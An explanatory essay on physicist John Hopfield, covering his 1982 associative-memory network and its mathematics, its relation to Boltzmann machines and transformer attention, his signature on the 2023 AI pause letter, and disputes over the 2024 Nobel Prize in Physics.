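# John Hopfield's warnings about AI systems that no one understands

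## Hopfield's career and the 1982 memory network

John Hopfield (born 1933) is an American physicist whose 1982 model of memory helped found the study of neural networks, the systems of simple connected units on which today's AI runs. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. On the day of the prize, he said that powerful AI systems that nobody understands unnerved him, and he told reporters that he was "worried about a world of control" (Tomlinson, 2024, *John Hopfield Wins Nobel in Physics for Work on Artificial Neural Networks*).

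### From solids to nerve cells

Hopfield's parents were both physicists, and he spent his childhood repairing bicycles and building simple radios. In a 2014 essay, which a university website later reposted as *John J. Hopfield talking about his research experience from solid state physics* (2024), he wrote of the physics he learned at home, "The central idea was that the world is understandable." On this view, a physicist can take things apart in any subject, work out how the pieces relate, and describe quantitatively how the whole behaves. Hopfield titled his Nobel lecture *Physics is a point of view* (2024), and that point of view partly explains why a machine that works but that nobody understands would bother him.

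Hopfield's doctoral thesis (Cornell, 1958) dealt with light inside crystals. The light mixes with the crystal's electronic excitations, and this mixture, which Hopfield named the polariton, travels through the crystal. In *Moving boundaries*, an appreciation of Hopfield, his Princeton colleague Bialek (2024) points out that in the late 1950s it was far from obvious that the natural moving parts of a material could differ so much from its constituent particles. Hopfield spent two years at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, then taught at Berkeley from 1961 and at Princeton from 1964, working mostly on semiconductors.

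Hopfield says that by 1968 he had run out of problems in solid-state physics that suited his talents. Robert Shulman, a chemist at Bell Labs, interested him in hemoglobin, the blood protein whose four iron atoms are far apart yet bind oxygen cooperatively. A few years later, while preparing lectures on biological physics, Hopfield estimated how well a cell's machinery could distinguish two amino acids that differ by a single small chemical group. He calculated about one mistake in 50, but the measured rate was about one in 3,000. After a month he concluded that both numbers were right and that the cell checks its choice twice, since 1/50 times 1/50 is 1/2,500. The second check uses energy, which explained why protein synthesis consumes so many high-energy molecules. He published the idea, called kinetic proofreading, in 1974. In this process, accuracy comes from the whole energy-driven chain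 of reactions rather than from any single binding site.

Hopfield came to neuroscience by accident, when the organiser of a small circle of brain scientists wanted a physicist in the group and invited him to speak. The question of how mind emerges from brain captivated him, and he thought the group would never answer it without mathematics. In the autumn of 1979 he began to experiment with nets of two-state neurons, but neither Princeton's physics department nor his group at Bell Labs had suitable computers. When Caltech offered him a chair in chemistry and biology, Princeton made no counteroffer, and he left in 1980. Caltech's computers, some neurobiology, and what he had learned from the physicist Philip Anderson about spin glasses (disordered magnets whose atoms push one another in conflicting directions) led to the 1982 paper, the first in which he used the word "neuron".

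He returned to Princeton in 1997, joining the department of molecular biology because his work had moved too far from physics for any physics department to recruit him. The members of the American Physical Society nevertheless elected him president, and he served in 2006. He took the vote as a statement that "this too is physics".

### How the network works

An ordinary computer fetches an item from memory by its address, whereas people can recall a whole memory from part of it. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) illustrated this kind of recall, called associative memory, with a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. A reader who supplies only "Wannier" and the year should get back the full citation, ideally even if they misspell the name as "Vannier". Hopfield observed that some physical systems already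 behave this way. A ball with friction, for example, rolls to the bottom of whichever valley it starts in. If each valley bottom represents a memory, then a damaged or partial version of that memory is a starting point on the slope, and recall is the ball's roll to the bottom.

To build such a landscape he needed very little. The network has N units, and each unit i has a state s_i, either +1 or −1. (The units of the 1982 paper were 1 or 0, for a nerve cell that fires or stays silent, with ±1 as a variant; the ±1 form makes the formulas simpler.) Every pair of units has a connection with a weight w_ij, the same in both directions, and no unit has a connection to itself. To store a set of patterns, one multiplies the values of units i and j in each pattern, adds up the products, and divides by N:

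w_ij = (1/N) × (sum over the patterns of value i × value j)

This is called the Hebb rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that the link between two nerve cells strengthens when they are active together. The weight between two units is positive if they mostly agree across the patterns and negative if they mostly disagree.

Recall then proceeds one unit at a time, in random order. Each unit's input is the weighted sum of the other units' states, h_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j. The unit is set to +1 if its input is positive and to −1 if it is negative. The next unit responds to the updated network. When no unit would change, the network has reached a stable state.

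Why should it ever get there? The answer is the energy function, a single number computed from the state of the whole network:

E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j, over all i ≠ j

Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, gives the proof by considering one flip at a time. Because the weights are symmetric, the terms of E that contain unit i add up to −s_i h_i. The update gives s_i the same sign as h_i, which makes −s_i h_i as low as it can be. So a flip lowers the energy by twice the size of the input, and a unit that does not flip leaves the energy unchanged. Since the energy never rises and the network has only finitely many states (2 to the power N), the flips must eventually stop.

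The guarantee does not hold in general if the weights between two units differ in the two directions. If all units update at the same moment, the network can alternate between two states forever. Even when the network settles, it reaches only a local minimum of the energy, which may not be the intended one.

### Eight units worked through

A network small enough to check by hand shows both the recall and the failure. Take eight units and store three patterns:

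- a = `++++----`
- b = `++--++--`
- c = `+-+-+-+-`

The overlap of a state with a pattern is the number of units that match minus the number that do not. The energy of a state in this network is 1.5 minus one sixteenth of the sum of its squared overlaps with the three patterns. Each pattern has an overlap of 8 with itself and 0 with the other two, so its energy is 1.5 − 64/16 = −2.5.

| State | Units 1 to 8 | Overlaps with a, b, c | Energy | Stable? |
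|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pattern a | `++++----` | 8, 0, 0 | −2.5 | yes |
| Mixture of a, b and c | `+++-+---` | 4, 4, 4 | −1.5 | yes |
| a with unit 1 flipped | `-+++----` | 6, −2, −2 | −1.25 | no |
| Same, after unit 8 flips | `-+++---+` | 4, −4, −4 | −1.5 | yes |

`+++-+---` is a spurious state, a stable state that was not stored but arises from the interaction of the stored patterns. Each unit takes the value it has in at least two of the three patterns. The result happens to be stable because every unit's input agrees with its value. For six of the units, the input is only 1/8 in size, compared with 5/8 for every unit of a stored pattern, but that is enough to keep them from changing.

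Damaging pattern a by flipping unit 1 raises the network's energy to −1.25. Only units 1 and 8 would then change if updated. If unit 1 is updated first, its input is +5/8, so it returns to + and the network is back at a, with an energy of −2.5. If unit 8 is updated first, it is pushed the wrong way. Units 1 and 8 have opposite values in all three patterns, so the weight between them, −3/8, is the strongest in the network, and with unit 1 wrongly at −, it makes unit 8 switch to +. The energy falls to −1.5. No unit, including unit 1, would now change, so the network stays in a spurious state, which is the majority vote of a and the mirror images of b and c. With updates in random order, the two outcomes are equally likely, so this single error among eight units makes recall fail half the time.

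The energy never rose in either run, as the proof guarantees. This network has fourteen stable states: the three patterns, their three mirror images (reversing every unit leaves the energy unchanged), and eight spurious mixtures.

### How much it can hold

Three patterns are far too many for a network of eight units to recall reliably. Hopfield ran computer simulations with 30 and with 100 units, storing random patterns. With 5 patterns in 100 units, the stored memories were almost always stable. With 15, about half of them settled into states with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest ended in states quite unlike the stored ones. From these results he put the limit at about 0.15N patterns for a network of N units. He also started 30-unit networks, each with five stored patterns, from random states. About 85 percent of the runs ended in a stored memory or its mirror image, 5 percent ended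 very near one, and 10 percent ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning".

A few years later, the physicists Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky applied the mathematics of spin glasses to the model and got the more exact figure of 0.138N. Dehghani stresses that this figure holds for random patterns stored by the Hebb rule in the limit of an infinitely large network, and that other learning rules or definitions of success give different figures. Hopfield's 0.15N is probably close to 0.138N partly by luck. His simulations used small networks of 1-or-0 units, and he estimated that the ±1 version, which the later theory describes, stores twice as many patterns at the same accuracy.

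Well below the limit, the network can correct large errors. In Dehghani's simulation, a network of 400 units stores 18 patterns (a load of 0.045N) and perfectly recovers a pattern with 28 percent of its units flipped. Past the limit, the landscape still has valleys, but they no longer correspond reliably to stored patterns. Adding too many memories therefore ruins the old ones as well as the new.

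### What "emergent" means in the title

The "abilities" of the title are recall, error correction, sorting a new input into the nearest known category, and a few weaker ones such as recognising that an input is familiar. They are "collective" and "emergent" in the sense that physicists use for magnetism: they belong to a large system of interacting parts and to none of the parts alone. No single unit in the network has a memory, a valley or a capacity, just as no single iron atom is a bar magnet. In a very large network, recall ends in a state that matches a stored memory almost perfectly if the load is below a critical level, but has almost no overlap with any stored memory if the load is above it. This is a phase transition, which for Bialek makes successful recall emergent in the same sense as magnetism.

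Hopfield was looking for properties of this sort that do not depend on the details of the parts. Sound waves need collisions between molecules, he wrote, but almost any law of force between the molecules will do. So he tested his network by changing its details. When he cut one direction of every connection, which removes the symmetry that the energy proof requires, the network still settled into stable states, but with more errors. When he replaced every weight with its sign, he had to store about a third fewer memories for the same accuracy.

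Memory in the 1982 network is emergent in that intuition about the parts doesn't reveal it, but analysis of the whole network can explain it. Each weight is a sum over all the patterns, so nobody can read a memory off any one connection, yet the theory of the whole predicts when recall will work, when it will fail, and what many of the failures will look like. On the day of the prize, Hopfield described emergence more strongly, speaking of properties "which you can't possibly intuit" from the parts, as Town Topics reported in *PU's John Hopfield Wins Nobel in Physics* (2024).

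### Later versions

Amari, Little and others had studied related networks in the 1970s, and Hinton and colleagues soon turned Hopfield's version into the Boltzmann machine, which learns the statistics of its data. Hopfield next addressed the obvious objection that his results might depend on units that switch cleanly between two values, which real nerve cells do not do. Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, replaced the switches with units whose output varies smoothly, in a circuit an electrical engineer could build. If the connections are symmetric and each unit's output always rises with its input, the network still has an energy function that never increases.

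The low storage limit lasted longer. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield addressed it by changing the shape of the energy valleys. In the original energy function, each stored pattern contributes the square of its overlap with the network's current state. Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a steeper function, such as a higher power, so that one strong match outweighs many weak ones.

In the eight-unit example, the sum of squares over the three patterns is 44 for the damaged a, 64 for a itself and 48 for the spurious state. A larger sum means a lower energy, so moving from the damaged a to either of the other two states lowers the energy. With fourth powers, the three sums are 1,328, 4,096 and 768. Moving to the spurious state would now raise the energy, so the network always recovers a. All eight mixtures also stop being stable.

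In general, a network of N units whose energy uses the power n can store on the order of N to the power n − 1 random patterns if a small error rate is acceptable. For recall without errors, the formula Dehghani derives gives roughly 11 patterns in a 100-unit network with squares, 360 with cubes and 7,200 with fourth powers. Other researchers then replaced the power with an exponential and proved that the number of storable patterns grows exponentially with N if the patterns are random or well separated.

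The exponential version led to the connection with current AI. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes text through repeated attention steps. Each step compares a "query" vector with a set of "key" vectors, converts the similarities into positive weights that add up to one (an operation named softmax), and returns the weighted average of a set of "value" vectors. In 2020 Ramsauer and colleagues wrote down an exponential Hopfield network with continuous states whose update is

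new state = weighted average of the stored patterns, with weights softmax(β × similarity to the current state)

where β controls how sharply the weights favour the best match. Set β to one over the square root of the vectors' length in components, use the stored patterns as both keys and values, and the formula is attention exactly. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes the result as a theorem that makes the associative-memory reading of attention precise, and points to a further design, the Energy Transformer, whose authors rebuilt the transformer block so that it does descend a single energy.

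Researchers are still using the correspondence to get results. Alemanno (2026), in *Attention over noisy examples*, asked when an attention step of this kind generalizes and when it memorizes. The network stores only noisy copies of hidden originals, and its cue is another noisy copy. If β is too low, unrelated examples outweigh the relevant ones. If β is too high, nearly all the weight falls on the closest example, and the network returns that example with its noise. In between, the weight spreads over the copies of the right original, and their majority vote recovers that original, which the network never received. One of Alemanno's illustrations has 16 copies of each original, with about a quarter of the pixels wrong in each copy. The theory predicts that the vote will get close to 99 percent of the pixels right.

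The same kind of majority vote that produced a false memory in the eight-unit network gives the correct answer here, which suggests that spurious states and generalization are closely related. The theory applies to random patterns, though. On images of handwritten digits and clothing, accuracy was highest at values of β beyond the point where the weight condenses onto single examples.

The equality covers only one step, in a special case, so a language model is not a Hopfield network. A working transformer learns separate transformations for its queries, keys and values, and combines attention with other kinds of layer. It passes each input once through a finite stack of different layers, whereas a Hopfield network repeats one symmetric update until it settles. The 1982 proof that energy cannot rise therefore guarantees nothing about what a language model will do.

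Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer in 2017 and did not derive it from the Hopfield network. Researchers established the mathematical link between the two three years later. Bialek, a strong admirer of Hopfield's work, calls large language models "very far from" the Hopfield model. He says ChatGPT might have come about without Hopfield networks or Boltzmann machines, but that both were part of the history that led to it.

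## Hopfield's signature on the 2023 letter calling for a pause

In March 2023 Hopfield, then 89 and a professor emeritus at Princeton, signed an open letter asking the largest AI developers to pause for six months. His name appeared near the top of the list of signatories. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. It was dated eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, its strongest language model at the time.

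### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly called on all AI laboratories to pause, immediately and for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they could not arrange one quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

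Laboratories and outside experts would use the six months to write common safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. A system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". People could keep using and improving existing models, and most AI research could continue. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. It cited technologies that society had already held back, including human cloning, as precedents. It also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and said that point had arrived.

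The letter's passages about understanding AI systems are the closest to Hopfield's later worries. The institute complained that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, "not even their creators", could understand or reliably control. It described the pause as a step back from "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

"Emergent" is also in the title of Hopfield's 1982 paper, where it refers to what the network can do only as a whole. AI researchers usually use "emergent capabilities", the letter's phrase, to mean skills that appear in a larger model when smaller ones showed little sign of them. Hopfield did not help write that phrase. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell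 and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign.

### The evidence that he signed

Names on this list need checking because some of the early ones were false. Before the press embargo ended, the names at the top included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates. Anthony Aguirre of the institute told Pirate Wires that both signatures "were fake" and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. The list also included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*. LeCun said on Twitter that he did not support the letter. The institute said that someone had shared the letter on social media too early and that people had then maliciously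 added names. On 31 March it stated that all the names at the top were genuine.

Hopfield was already on the list by 29 March, when Losey (2023) copied the letter and some of its signatories in *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* Hopfield is thirteenth in that copy, described as "inventor of associative neural networks", and Altman and Gates no longer appear. A second copy from the same month, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), gives him the same description but puts him fourteenth. The chief executive of Getty Images is just above him in that copy but far down the page in Losey's. The two copies were therefore probably made at different times, and the institute kept Hopfield's entry while rearranging the names around it.

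Two days after the physics prize was announced, Aguirre (2024), in *FLI Statement on Nobel Prize Winners*, repeated that Hopfield had signed in March 2023. All of this evidence comes from the institute, which had an obvious interest in claiming a new Nobel laureate. But it made the claim when public attention to Hopfield was greatest, and he could easily have denied it. LeCun disowned his supposed signature within days, but there is no sign that Hopfield ever did, so it is reasonable to treat Hopfield's as genuine.

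Hopfield seems to have published no explanation for signing. By contrast, Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* quotes Bengio as saying that AI had accelerated unexpectedly and that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. Hopfield's remarks on the day of the prize are weak evidence of what he thought in March 2023, because they came a year and a half later, when AI had changed a good deal.

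### Why other people signed

Some other signatories did give their reasons. In the spring of 2023, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find and nearly every early signatory connected to MIT for *Why They're Worried* (2023). They got 37 contributions from 143 emails and spoke with 21 signatories in person. They wrote that more than 50,000 people had signed by then. The institute's page now shows 31,810, perhaps because of later vetting.

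Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several did not think a pause was the right step. Most did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. But they shared a belief that developers were moving too fast, and they wanted to say so in public.

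Some signatories hoped to give developers an excuse for caution, since a company that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, wanted to reach regulators, who he thought could make a difference that a thousand signatures could not. Others mainly wanted the public to pay attention.

When Struckman and Kupiec asked what was wrong with moving fast, the answers ranged from disinformation and fraud to weapons and lost jobs. They trace nearly all of these concerns to developers' limited understanding of what happens between a model's input and its output. Alessandro Saffiotti, who runs a robotics laboratory in Sweden, told them that people were building systems too complex to understand or control and might still use them where lives are at stake. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), said that a designer who gives a system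 an objective cannot know beforehand how the system will maximise it. He also objected to testing AI systems on the public, which civil engineers do not do with a new kind of bridge.

These answers show that a signature on the letter is a poor guide to what the signatory believed, even about the pause. They are less useful for estimating how common each view was, because the paper was written for a university course and about three quarters of the people emailed did not contribute. Those who did may well have had more to say, or more reservations, than the rest. Hopfield is not among the signatories whose reasons are given by name. He was high enough on the list to have received an email, and some contributors stayed anonymous, but nothing connects him with any of the answers.

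### Objections to the letter

The most practical complaint was that the letter was vague. Altman said it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that it contained no definition of a model's power and no method of verifying that laboratories had stopped. The institute replied that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to all runs above some threshold. Such a threshold would be measurable, but it would miss improvements that come from better methods using the same computation, and somebody would still have to inspect the data centres. The institute conceded that building such oversight would take longer than six months.

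Andrew Ng, a deep-learning researcher, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He saw AI already helping people in education, healthcare and food, and he argued that only governments could enforce a halt. He thought that governments pausing technologies they do not understand would be bad for competition and set a terrible precedent. The benefits he had in mind came largely from systems the letter would not have affected, since it applied only to the few developers able to train something stronger than GPT-4. His point about enforcement is more serious. The institute responded by citing the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists and government experts agreed on rules for recombinant DNA after biologists had halted some of their own experiments. Most of the people who signed the 2023 letter, however, were asking others to stop their work.

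The institute also argued that the laboratories might secretly welcome a pause. If each fears that its rivals will carry on, none will stop, even if all would rather go slower. A joint public commitment would remove that fear, which is why the letter called for a pause that could be verified and that included everyone. Critics also worried that other countries would catch up, and the institute answered that six months was too short for that. This may be true of a single pause, but the answer is less convincing if the safety work takes years.

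Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the letter's framing. The first work the institute cited to support its warnings was a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models. Bender said the paper was about the concentration of power in human hands, oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural environment, not "too powerful A.I." Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the letter would add to the hype around AI and benefit the companies it was meant to restrain. He thought the real danger was that existing models, once connected to the internet, would make mistakes that cost people money or hurt them.

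The institute answered that present harms should also be addressed and that it had supported measures against them. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest that the two camps agreed more than this exchange implies, since many signatories were more worried about current problems than about extinction. The remaining disagreement is about emphasis. Narayanan thought the letter made it harder to tackle harms that were already occurring, while Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive among the interviewees, called it the only way to get so much attention from the press and regulators.

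### What came of it

The pause never happened. Six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, and he blamed a "race to the bottom" that their executives were stuck in.

The letter helped make such appeals normal. In May 2023 several people who had not signed it, including Sam Altman, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced than the letter Altman had criticised. The statement also contained no request to stop anything, which probably made it easier for the heads of AI companies to sign. Geoffrey Hinton's name comes first in the main part of the list, and Hopfield's is not among the several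 hundred that follow.

On 22 October 2025, the institute made a stronger demand in its Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks until there is broad scientific consensus that such AI can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, counts five Nobel laureates among the first signatories: Hinton, Beatrice Fihn, Frank Wilczek, John Mather and Daron Acemoğlu. Hopfield was therefore not one of the first signatories. The number of laureates was still five when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures. The total has since passed 134,000,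 and there is no sign that Hopfield has signed.

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), adopted at the Vatican in July 2026, calls on governments and companies to make possible a "coordinated slowdown" of the most advanced AI, with verification and outside evaluations. The participants adopted it as a body and the text carries no names, so it is not evidence of Hopfield's view either way. The pause letter is the only appeal of this kind that he is known to have signed.

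In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the AI company Anthropic warned of the risks of AI that improves itself and considered a pause. In September the institute welcomed calls by world leaders at the UN for pacing and coordination, but wanted practical measures. A few days later it urged immediate pressure on AI companies to limit the use of such self-improvement.

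## The 2024 physics prize shared with Hinton, and the objections to it

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable ...". They split the 11 million Swedish kronor equally. The academy's *Press release* (2024) credits Hopfield with an associative memory that stores and reconstructs patterns, and Hinton with a method that finds characteristic features in data by itself. Hinton developed this method, the Boltzmann machine, between 1983 and 1985 with others including Terrence Sejnowski, a former doctoral student of Hopfield's.

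### From Hopfield's network to the Boltzmann machine

A Hopfield network only moves downhill in energy, so it can get stuck in a false memory. Hinton and his colleagues made the updates random. A unit usually takes the state with the lower energy but sometimes takes the other one, and a number called the temperature, T, controls how often. If the two choices differ in energy by ΔE, the unit takes the higher one with probability 1/(1 + e^(ΔE/T)). A network that runs like this for long enough visits each state with a probability that physicists know as the Boltzmann distribution:

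P(state) ∝ e^(−E/T)

In the eight-unit example, one unlucky update left the network in a spurious state with an energy of −1.5. The network can leave that state only if unit 8 flips back, which Hopfield's rule forbids because it would raise the energy to −1.25. At a temperature of 0.25, unit 8 flips back in about 27 percent of its updates. If unit 1 then updates before unit 8 updates again, unit 1 almost always takes its correct value, which returns the network to the stored pattern. Over a long run, the network spends about 55 times as long in the stored pattern as in the spurious state.

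The Boltzmann machine also has a different purpose, which is to learn how often various patterns occur in its data so that it can produce new examples of the same kind. Connections between pairs of data units cannot always capture these frequencies. Suppose the data have three units, and the third is +1 when the first two agree and −1 when they differ. If the four permitted patterns are equally common, any two of the units look unrelated, so a network of just these three units learns nothing and goes on producing all eight possible patterns equally often. Adding one unit connected to all three is enough to separate the permitted patterns from the others. Such units, which the data never set directly, are called hidden units.

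To train the machine, Hinton and his colleagues compared two kinds of run. In one they held the visible units at examples from the data and let only the hidden units update. In the other they let every unit update freely. For each pair of units they measured how often both were active together, and then changed the weight between them:

change in w_ij ∝ (how often both are active with data) − (how often both are active when running freely)

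Learning stops when the two frequencies match for every pair. Each weight depends only on its own two units, as in the Hebb rule. But every step needs two long simulations, so the full machine was of little practical use at first. Hinton later found a fast, approximate way to train a simpler version with connections only between visible and hidden units. In 2006 he, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh used it to prepare deep networks (networks with many layers) for training, one layer at a time. Other methods have since replaced it. Bialek reports that Hinton called these stacks of machines "historical enzymes" in his Nobel lecture.

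Developers now train most neural networks, including language models, by backpropagation, which uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how each weight contributed to the error in a network's output. The Academy's press release does not mention it. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) describes it as a separate advance of 1986 by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams, who "reinvented" a scheme that others had already applied to related problems. The committee wrote that the prize recognises research exploiting the similarity between neural networks and physicists' models of magnets. Backpropagation does not depend on that similarity, so it can hardly be the main reason for the award.

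### Whether the work is physics

Paweł Mazurek, deputy director of an informatics institute at the University of Gdańsk, thought the award was an odd one for physics. In *Mean physicists may point out* (2024), he said the committee was rewarding neither a fundamental contribution to our understanding of the world nor a groundbreaking experimental method. He compared the award to the 1912 prize, which went to Gustaf Dalén for automatic regulators used in lighthouses. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had a narrower complaint in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, where he found it unclear what exactly Hinton had won for and how that work had advanced physics.

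The Nobel Committee for Physics bases its main reply on two formulas that Hopfield's network shares with magnets. The weighted input to a unit in the network has the same form as the field that aligns an atom's magnetism with that of its neighbours, and the network's energy has the same form as a magnet's. The committee also listed uses of neural networks in physics, from the search for the Higgs boson to an image of the Milky Way made with neutrinos. This argument is weaker, because physicists use many tools, such as statistics, that nobody would call physics.

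Bialek offers a better defense of the prize, arguing that the work also changed physics. Hopfield's paper appeared just after Giorgio Parisi had solved an important model of spin glasses, and it gave physicists many new problems to which they could apply the same mathematics. They went on to find phase transitions in learning and in hard computing problems. Bialek adds that what counts as physics has changed before. Physicists once derided the study of solids as "squalid state physics", and for decades general relativity was studied mostly in mathematics departments. He would define physics by its style of inquiry rather than its subject matter.

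Hopfield takes the same view. On the day of the prize, the Washington Post asked him how the work fitted into physics, and he replied, "What defines the field of physics?" The audience at Princeton, where he appeared by video from England, applauded at length, according to Princeton University's *Princeton's John Hopfield receives Nobel Prize in physics* (2024). He later defended his move into biology, telling The Daily Princetonian (2024) that "there's a physics to how life works".

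A definition this broad would also count a good deal of economics as physics, but Hopfield's network qualifies without it. The network has an energy function and a phase transition that physicists calculated with their own methods, and it would be strange to count magnets as physics and exclude it. The Boltzmann machine is a harder case, since its mathematics comes from statistical physics but its inventors wanted to build a machine that learns, not to explain a physical system.

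### Who had the ideas first

The award's harshest critic is Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA who co-invented a widely used network for processing sequences. In March 2025 he called it "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a reply to Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), an announcement of a discussion about the prize. Schmidhuber has a stake in the dispute, because some of the early work he says Hinton ignored is his own. But his claims about Hopfield concern other people's papers and are fairly easy to check.

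Several researchers had built associative memories before 1982. In *Information Processing Using a Model of Associative Memory*, Nakano and Nagumo (1971) described the Associatron, which stored many items in the same set of connections and recalled a whole item from a part of it. They simulated one with 180 neurons and outlined a hardware version with 25. Nakano published a fuller account in 1972, and James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen independently proposed similar memories that year.

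Also in 1972, the Japanese mathematical engineer Shun-ichi Amari analysed networks of on/off units whose weights are correlations between the stored patterns. Such a network recalls a stored pattern when given a similar one. Amari also extended the model to sequences of patterns. In a companion paper, *Pattern Learning by Self-Organizing Nets of Threshold Elements* (1972), he worked out the condition under which a network turns a set of patterns into a stable state, and offered this as a theory for machines such as the Associatron.

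The link to magnetism also predates 1982. Little (1974), in *The Existence of Persistent States in the Brain*, compared lasting patterns of brain activity with the long-range order of a magnet, in which distant atoms line up. His model updated all the neurons at the same time, and the timing of their signals was central to it.

Hopfield presented his 1982 paper as a new model of an "old and fundamental question". He cited Little's paper and two by Amari from 1977 and 1978, and referred to earlier work for the storage rule, but he cited neither Nakano nor Amari's 1972 papers. Schmidhuber says the Amari papers Hopfield cited are on a separate topic, self-organisation. Amari said much the same in JST's *Japan's Top Researcher in Neural Networks*, and did not know what kind of mistake had led Hopfield to cite them. But at least the title of the 1977 paper, *Neural theory of association and concept-formation*,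 is close to Hopfield's subject.

Hopfield mainly added the energy proof, for units that update one at a time, and the estimate of the network's capacity. Schmidhuber grants him both but says that updating one unit at a time hardly matters in practice. That may be true of large networks with few memories, but not of the eight-unit example. If all its units update together, the copy of pattern a with unit 1 wrong becomes a copy with unit 8 wrong, then changes back, and keeps alternating forever.

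The energy function mattered most for later work because it made possible the spin-glass analysis by Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky. The physicist and neuroscientist David Kleinfeld acknowledges Amari's 1972 model as a precedent. But in *Nobel honors for John Hopfield, who ushered attractor dynamics into neuroscience* (2024), he credits Hopfield with tying the model to statistical mechanics and opening a path from memory to computation in general. Kleinfeld and Bialek know Hopfield personally and admire him, but the later physics literature supports them on this.

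Hopfield's 1984 paper on smoothly varying units is more open to the objection that others had the idea first. Michael Cohen and Stephen Grossberg had published a similar energy-like function for such networks in 1983, building on Grossberg's work from 1978, and Hopfield did not cite it. Grossberg complained about this on a mailing list after the prize. The physicist Sara Solla, whose message appears in Grossberg's *Some scientific history that I experienced* (2024), answered that Grossberg was deliberately ignoring Hopfield's 1982 paper, which had nearly 28,000 citations. The date helps her case because it is earlier than Cohen and Grossberg's paper, but the citation count shows the 1982 paper's influence, not its originality.

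The charge of plagiarism is too strong, because nothing in this record shows that Hopfield had read the 1972 papers, and Schmidhuber allows that the copying may have been unintentional. Schmidhuber's complaint about credit is better founded. He points out that Hopfield still left Amari's 1972 work out of a survey of Hopfield networks in 2007. The Nobel committee did little better, acknowledging Nakano, Amari and Little only through reference numbers attached to one sentence about models inspired by magnets.

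Schmidhuber cites earlier work against Hinton. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained networks with several layers in Ukraine in 1965, and Amari published a way to train the middle layers by many small corrections in 1967. Amari considers the idea behind the 1986 backpropagation paper the same as his own. These are serious claims about the origins of deep learning, but they do less to undermine Hinton's prize because the citation rests mainly on the Boltzmann machine.

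Amari has been more generous than Schmidhuber. Two days after the announcement, he said in *Comment from Dr. Shun-ichi Amari* (2024) that he was very pleased. He credited Hopfield with drawing many theoretical physicists into the field and added that the field's origins lay partly in Japan. He later told JST that a model identical to Hopfield's had already appeared there, and that he had considered leaving out "partly". He kept the word because he respected earlier pioneers such as Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist who built an early learning machine. In 2025 Amari received the Kyoto Prize, a major Japanese award, for his work on the theory of AI and on information geometry, which applies geometry to families of probability distributions.

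### Whether the prize rewarded AI's fame

The day after the physics prize, the Academy gave half of the chemistry prize to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Some scientists concluded that the Academy had fallen for the hype about AI, and Bialek recalls a suggestion that ChatGPT should get the literature prize next. The software developer Ciro Santilli wrote in *The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics was not in Physics* that the committee had been "completely swept away by the AI boom".

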